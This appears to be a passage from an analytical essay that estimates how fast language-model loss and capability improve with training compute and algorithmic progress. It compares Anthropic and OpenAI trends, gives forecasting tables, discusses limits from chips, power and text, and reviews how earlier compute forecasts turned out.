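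METR thinks that Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR suggests this may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

Whether Anthropic sped up depends on which models one counts. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Claude Mythos Preview, then slightly more slowly, by about 0.017 a year, from Mythos Preview to Claude Opus 5.5. If the best unreleased model is the endpoint instead, the loss has fallen by 0.043 a year since April, about double the rate up to Mythos Preview.

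Part of that doubling could come from dating some models by their release and others by when they existed internally. In August, Anthropic already had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.238, about the same as Claude Fable 5.2's, which it released later. A line that starts with released models and ends with unreleased ones includes the release delay only at the start, so loss appears to fall faster than it did.

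Over a longer period, the two companies' progress looks similar. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's fell by 15% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month after GPT-4o, to Claude Fable 5.2. With the best unreleased models included, both figures are 19%.

We would expect this if OpenAI had caught up by making in less than a year the progress that took Anthropic longer. The match could still be a coincidence, since the same percentage can represent different amounts of progress on different text. The comparison also depends on the starting point. From March 2023, when both GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out, OpenAI's loss fell by 16% and Anthropic's by 24%.

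Neither record consists only of the kind of training runs that scaling laws describe. Nesov suspects that both companies sometimes continue pretraining an existing model instead of starting again, and guesses that Claude Fable 5.2 is Claude Fable 5 with more training. Continued pretraining lowers the loss, but usually leaves the model trained on more text than is best for its size. A curve through both kinds of model therefore reflects a company's release decisions as well as its scaling law.

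### Frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic also disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that outsiders often overestimate the figure. According to backslashN, he clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining.

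These models took less compute than Epoch AI estimates for Grok-3, which came out in February 2025. Kaplan concludes that most of the recent growth in ability came from algorithmic progress, and that loss is a far better measure of ability than total training compute. According to 机器之心, he also thinks a company could stay at the frontier without any run exceeding 10^26 FLOP.

His claim is about the final training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments and for generating training data. The total for one model may also leave out compute used for another, such as the pretraining of a larger model whose outputs it learns from.

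Nesov thinks the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Claude Opus 5.5, may be exceptions that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, while the earlier Opus models took less.

The disclosure is a problem for anyone who infers a model's compute from its ability, because such estimates assume that a given ability still takes as much compute as it did for older models. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, as the highest estimate in the section on algorithms suggests, an ability that took 6 × 10^26 FLOP last year takes only 10^26 FLOP now. An analyst using last year's relationship would overestimate the new model's compute by a factor of six.

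Estimates based on prices and running costs can be wrong too. Nesov had used the prices and likely running costs of Anthropic's models to guess that the Opus 4 series took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, assuming 650 billion active parameters (those that run for each token) and 120 training tokens per parameter. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered these assumptions to about 450 billion and 60. By the 6ND rule, this reduces training compute from 3.0 × 10^26 to 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of about four. Prices alone couldn't have determined the model's size, because a smaller model that uses its chips inefficiently can cost as much to run as a larger one that uses them efficiently.

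Overestimating compute also means underestimating algorithmic progress, because researchers who estimate progress from benchmark scores attribute to better methods whatever improvement compute doesn't explain. Suppose they compare models two years apart and overestimate the newer model's compute by a factor of four. They will underestimate the gain from better methods by the same factor over the two years, or by a factor of two a year, so a true sixfold yearly gain would look like a threefold one.

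## How much compute will further progress in language modelling need?

Taken together, simple baselines and scaling laws suggest a pessimistic argument:

1. Simple methods already achieve most of what the best models achieve.
2. Each further gain takes a large multiple of the compute.
3. Language modelling follows this pattern.
4. Further progress will therefore need more compute than anyone can supply.

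The conclusion follows from these premises only if developers can't multiply their compute, or get the same effect from better methods, fast enough to matter, and for most targets they can.

### Testing the premises

Whether simple methods achieve most of the performance depends on the measure. In bits per word, a 5-gram model, which counts five-word sequences, achieved 92% of an LSTM's improvement over uniform guessing. On MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Chinchilla scored 67.6%, a 5-gram model would do no better than guessing. On either measure, the compute needed for the next gain doesn't depend on how much of the last one counting achieved, so the baseline's share doesn't help forecast it.

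Lowering the loss further takes large multiples of compute. Halving the reducible loss takes 49 times as much compute by the corrected Hoffmann fit, and 91 times by the published one. Gains in ability can come with hardly any change in loss, as when o3 scored 18 points above GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such gains still take compute for reinforcement learning and longer answers, but we can't work out how much from the exponents for pretraining loss.

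Language modelling follows a power law over the range researchers have tested, but a different one from image recognition, so Thompson and colleagues' projection of 10^33 FLOP for 1% error on ImageNet does not apply to language models. A scaling law also describes the effect of compute with methods held fixed, but methods have kept improving. According to Kaplan, these improvements kept most of Anthropic's 2026 models under 10^26 FLOP.

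The remaining assumption is that compute grows by a steady factor each year. Any target that needs a fixed multiple of compute then takes a fixed time to reach. If compute grows fivefold each year, a 49-fold increase takes less than two and a half years.

### From a target to a date

A forecast of this kind has four steps:

1. Choose a target and the measure it uses.
2. Convert it into M, the multiple of today's compute that today's methods would need.
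3. Find how fast effective compute is growing. If physical training compute grows p-fold a year and algorithms make it g times as effective, the time needed is ln M / ln(p × g) years.
4. Check whether the chips, money, power and text will exist by then.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. This figure already includes better hardware. Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold, which multiply to about 5, so adding hardware progress again would count it twice.

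The table compares fourfold growth in training compute with the latest growth rate. It then shows what happens if compute grows only as fast as sales of new AI chips (2.5-fold), or if budgets stay flat and only chips improve (1.49-fold). The last column gives the figures for halving the total loss under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law.

| Training compute, growth per year | Gain from algorithms per year | Years to 49 times | Years to 91 times | Years to a million times |
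|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | none | 2.8 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 5 | none | 2.4 | 2.8 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 6 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 4.1 |
| 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| 1.49 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 10.0 |
| 1.49 | none | 9.8 | 11.3 | 35 |

The choice of target affects the wait most. Moving from the 49-fold target to the millionfold one makes the wait about three and a half times as long at any growth rate. The gain from algorithms has the next largest effect, and raising it from nothing to sixfold a year roughly halves the wait. Moderate errors in the required multiple matter much less, because the wait depends on its logarithm. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms add 2.7-fold, needing twice as much compute as expected adds about three months.

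A forecast should use a rate of algorithmic progress measured for the same target it predicts. The sixfold estimate by Ho and colleagues is for benchmark scores, so using it to forecast loss gives too optimistic a result. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) also separates the two. Its guess is that overall progress was worth about 4.5-fold a year on useful tasks but somewhat under threefold for loss alone, partly because developers had shifted their attention to reinforcement learning and better data.

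MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives much higher estimates. It looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far, and finds that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a few models drive the result, mainly Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match theirs. The catch-up rate is useful for predicting when a model trained with less compute will match an existing one, but forecasting the frontier requires the rate at which the most efficient methods improve.

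Steady growth is an assumption. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham estimated that OpenAI's loss fell about seven times as fast after early 2026 as before, so a forecast based on either period alone would have been badly wrong about the other.

### Chips, money, power and text

Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, lists GPT-6 Astra as the model with the highest estimated training compute, about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute estimate, so larger training runs may exist.

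The table shows what each target would physically require, starting from Astra, if each year training compute grew fivefold and better algorithms added a further 2.7-fold. It assumes a 100-day run on Nvidia H100 chips, each running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, about 40% of its peak speed. Prices are based on the 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar that Epoch AI used for 2023 in a forecasting model called the Direct Approach, with FLOP per dollar rising 49% a year. The amounts of text are calculated from the corrected Hoffmann fit.

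| | 49 times the effective compute | A million times |
|---|---|---|
| Time from Astra's release | 1.5 years | 5.3 years |
| Part supplied by better algorithms | 4.4 times | about 200 times |
| Physical compute | 1.0 × 10^28 FLOP | 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| H100 chips, or the equivalent | 3 million | 1.4 billion |
| Cost of the final run | $4 billion | $450 billion |
| Training text | 165 trillion tokens | 3,300 trillion tokens |

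The 49-fold target looks feasible. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, a few months before the run would be due. The cost is also within reach. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

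The millionfold target does not look feasible on this schedule. A 100-day run would take about 390 sites the size of Hyperion, and a year-long run would take more than 100. Today's largest data centres draw almost a gigawatt, roughly the power used by a million American homes. At a gigawatt for every 1.5 million H100s, the 100-day run would need nearly 1,000 gigawatts, though more efficient chips would lower that. The price covers only the share of the chips' working life that the run uses, so buying them would cost several times more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts all AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year.

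The pessimistic argument is therefore right about halving the total loss. But the figure of a million comes from a scaling law with no floor on the loss. If the floor in the corrected fit is roughly right, no amount of compute could halve the total loss, so halving it is a poor test of whether useful progress can continue.

Developers may run short of text before they run short of compute. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which developers would use up between 2026 and 2032. The 165 trillion tokens in the table fit within that, but the run would need about 340 trillion if algorithms stopped improving and the whole factor of 49 had to come from physical compute. Developers could repeat text, generate more of it or train on video, but the scaling laws behind these forecasts assume fresh text of the same quality.

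Construction time limits how much compute companies can add in the short term. According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the compute available to companies in 2028 will depend largely on the sites they have already started, and extra money can't quickly change that.

### If compute growth slows

Training compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips. The total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The capacity sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI could grow their compute faster than the total because revenue and investment let them take a larger share of it. Once they have most of the supply, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can expand production.

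A single training run is still far from that limit. Repeating Astra's training run in 100 days would take about 270,000 H100s, less than 2% of the 15 million or more that Longterm Wiki lists for the world. But developers also need chips for experiments and for serving users, and Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. Larger models also need more chips to serve users. Lohn (2023) calculates in *Scaling AI* that if developers follow Hoffmann's advice on model size, the cost of running a model grows as the square root of its training cost, so a model trained with 100 times the budget costs ten times as much to run.

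Training compute has also grown because training runs have become longer, but this source of growth has a limit. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs have been getting longer by a factor of 1.4 a year. On that trend, they would last a full year by around 2029, with a 90% interval of 2026 to 2036, and much longer runs seem unlikely. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

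Developers may also choose to slow down. In a reply on backslashN's page, Nesov mentions a pretraining run that Anthropic has voluntarily delayed until January 2027, and guesses that it will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

How much a slowdown would delay progress depends on whether better algorithms also need more compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they do. Their measure of progress is METR's time horizon, and they reason as follows:

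1. The time horizon depends on effective training compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute. New ideas may get harder to find, so steady progress requires ever more of it.
3. After a while, algorithmic efficiency settles at a growth rate proportional to that of experimental compute.
4. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, both sources of progress slow down in the same proportion as total compute.

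The result is

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of compute,

where all growth rates are logarithmic. γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%, and r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of experimental compute. If compute doubles every ten months instead of every five, the time horizon also takes twice as long to double.

Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. They forecast that models will reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. If the time horizon is measured on tasks that models complete 80% of the time instead of half the time, they reach one month seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has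 to happen after the slowdown.

To test whether γ is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic axes, a single slope explained 91% of the variation in time horizon within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after they adjusted for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. But the line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

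Their forecast also starts from a seven-month doubling time, but METR's more recent plot showed four months. If the faster rate lasts until the slowdown, models will pass more milestones before then and the delays will be shorter.

The assumption that only compute limits research is more doubtful. If the work of human or AI researchers also matters and keeps growing, algorithms can improve faster than the model by Whitfill and colleagues allows. In that model, progress would slow by half if the growth rate of compute halved. On the ability scale of Ho and colleagues, fivefold growth in compute adds about 0.27 a year and better software adds 0.30, so the same change would slow progress by about a quarter if software were unaffected. The true figure is probably between these, because some algorithms help more in larger runs, as Davidson discusses, so part of the progress in software depends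 on compute.

Lu considers a developer whose energy and equipment stay the same from year to year, so that only efficiency can improve. If efficiency doubles d times a year and a is the compute exponent, the share of the reducible loss that remains after t years is

[1 + (2^(dt) − 1) / (d × ln 2)]^(−a).

The formula adds up compute over the years, as if the developer kept training one model. With no efficiency gains, reaching 49 times the first year's compute would take 48 more years. If efficiency doubled every two years, a rate Lu uses and likens to Moore's law, it would take about eight. If chips improved 1.49-fold a year and algorithms 2.7-fold, efficiency would double about twice a year, and it would take three years.

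Lu's claim that scaling needs repeated efficiency doublings is therefore convincing for a developer with a fixed budget, but a developer with a growing budget depends on them less. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms don't improve, reaching 49 times the compute takes 2.4 years. Better chips account for a factor of less than three, and spending rises about 20-fold to cover the rest.

### How earlier forecasts have done

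In 2020, Gwern estimated how much compute a model would need to predict text as well as people do. Judging from a test in which models guess the last word of a passage, Gwern took GPT-3's loss to be about twice the human level. Gwern then extrapolated a power law relating loss to compute, with an exponent of 0.048 and no lower limit on loss, and got 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute. That would have cost roughly $10 trillion at the time. If the cost halved every 16 months, it would reach $1 billion in 2038. If the largest projects instead kept doubling their compute every 3.4 months, one would have enough by about 2027.

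Compute grew more slowly than the assumed doubling every 3.4 months, which would have multiplied GPT-3's compute by several million by September 2026. Astra used only about 3,000 times as much as GPT-3. The cost estimate was probably too pessimistic, because its 16-month halving time came from Hernandez and Brown's study of image networks, which measured algorithmic progress and left out cheaper chips. If algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year and chips 1.49-fold, the cost would fall from $10 trillion to $1 billion in less than seven years, or by about 2027.

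The larger problem was the target of halving the loss. Later fits include a floor below which the loss cannot fall, and under those fits a model like GPT-3 could never halve its total loss on ordinary web text, however much compute it had. Models have still become far more useful, so halving the loss was not necessary for progress.

Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) used benchmark scores as the target. GPT-3's developers had trained eight models of different sizes on the same amount of text, which was far more than the small ones needed, so plotting scores against model size would have understated the benefit of scaling. Finnveden instead plotted each score against loss and used one of Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to convert loss into compute. The scores ran from zero for random guessing to one for the best possible result, and Finnveden extrapolated them with both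 straight lines and S-curves.

The extrapolation implied that near-perfect scores would need at least three orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 used, and that five or six would more likely than not be enough. That much compute would have cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices. After allowing for better software, possible shortages of text and five to ten years of hardware progress, Finnveden lowered the likely cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion.

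The compute side of this forecast has held up well. Astra's physical compute is about 3.5 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's. With algorithms improving 2.7-fold a year, its effective compute is about six orders of magnitude higher. At the prices used above, the final run would have cost around $700 million, slightly below the bottom of Finnveden's range.

Some scores rose sooner than expected. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got 95.3% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, with only about 70 times GPT-3's compute. Passage-completion tests were already among GPT-3's strongest, so HellaSwag may not be typical. Finnveden had thought the S-curves were more likely to underestimate progress than overestimate it. Finnveden's forecast did better than Gwern's mainly because it allowed for falling costs and used a target that models could reach.

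Lohn's forecast for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was about programming. OpenAI had found that GPT-4's success on a set of programming problems followed a power law in compute, and Lohn converted compute into dollars by assuming GPT-4 cost $100 million.

| Spending on training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% |
| $1 billion | about 80% |
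| $1 trillion | 91% |

The record was already 94.4% when the forecast came out, because someone had adapted GPT-4 to programming. Lohn reported this and concluded that inventive use of existing models was beating larger ones. The forecast may well be right about what scale alone would achieve, but it overestimated the money needed for a 91% score by a factor of thousands.

Lohn also argued that growth in training compute was slowing. The gap between successive GPT models had roughly doubled each time, from 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and OpenAI said it wasn't training GPT-5. Growth did slow, from more than 11-fold a year in the 2010s (doubling every 3.4 months) to fivefold a year since 2020. But compute kept growing fivefold a year after 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025.

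Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) set the most ambitious target, AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. It starts from the idea that if nobody can tell a model's scientific papers from an expert's, the model can do the reasoning that goes into them. The reducible loss measures how far a model's predictions are from real text, so it also determines how much text a judge needs to tell the two apart. Using the corrected Hoffmann fit, a simplified version goes like this:

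1. Chinchilla's reducible loss is 0.16 nats per token. An ideal judge therefore gains about 0.16 nats of evidence from each token and needs about 14 tokens to become 90% sure.
2. People are worse judges. Epoch AI's median guess is that they need 53 times as much text, which gives about 730 tokens.
3. The middle of its range for the length at which the text should still pass as an expert's is about 21,000 tokens. Reaching that means cutting the reducible loss by a factor of 29.
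4. With a compute exponent of 0.178, that takes about 160 million times Chinchilla's compute, or roughly 10^32 FLOP.

Epoch AI treats such figures as a soft upper bound, because a model can be competent without writing exactly as people do. It therefore moved its estimates towards 10^25 FLOP, which would lower 10^32 to about 10^30. Comparing the requirements with projected effective compute gave a 57% chance of reaching the target by 2030, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI stressed that these outputs weren't its overall view. It also made several corrections in the model's first months, including a fix for a bug that had sometimes produced extremely low requirements.

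It is too early to judge the model's median forecast. The model gave such AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so its failure to arrive by then is no evidence against the model. The model's assumptions about growth have held up reasonably well. It put the cost of the largest run in 2023 at $61 million and expected rapid growth from there, and Astra's estimated cost is more than ten times that figure.

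The amount of compute needed is much less certain than the growth rates. Epoch AI used an internal poll to estimate how much worse people are than an ideal judge, and the 15th to 85th percentile range was 10 to 290 times. In the simplified version, the high end requires about 180 million times as much compute as the low end, before any adjustment for the upper bound. At the latest growth rates, the uncertainty in this guess shifts the date by about seven years.
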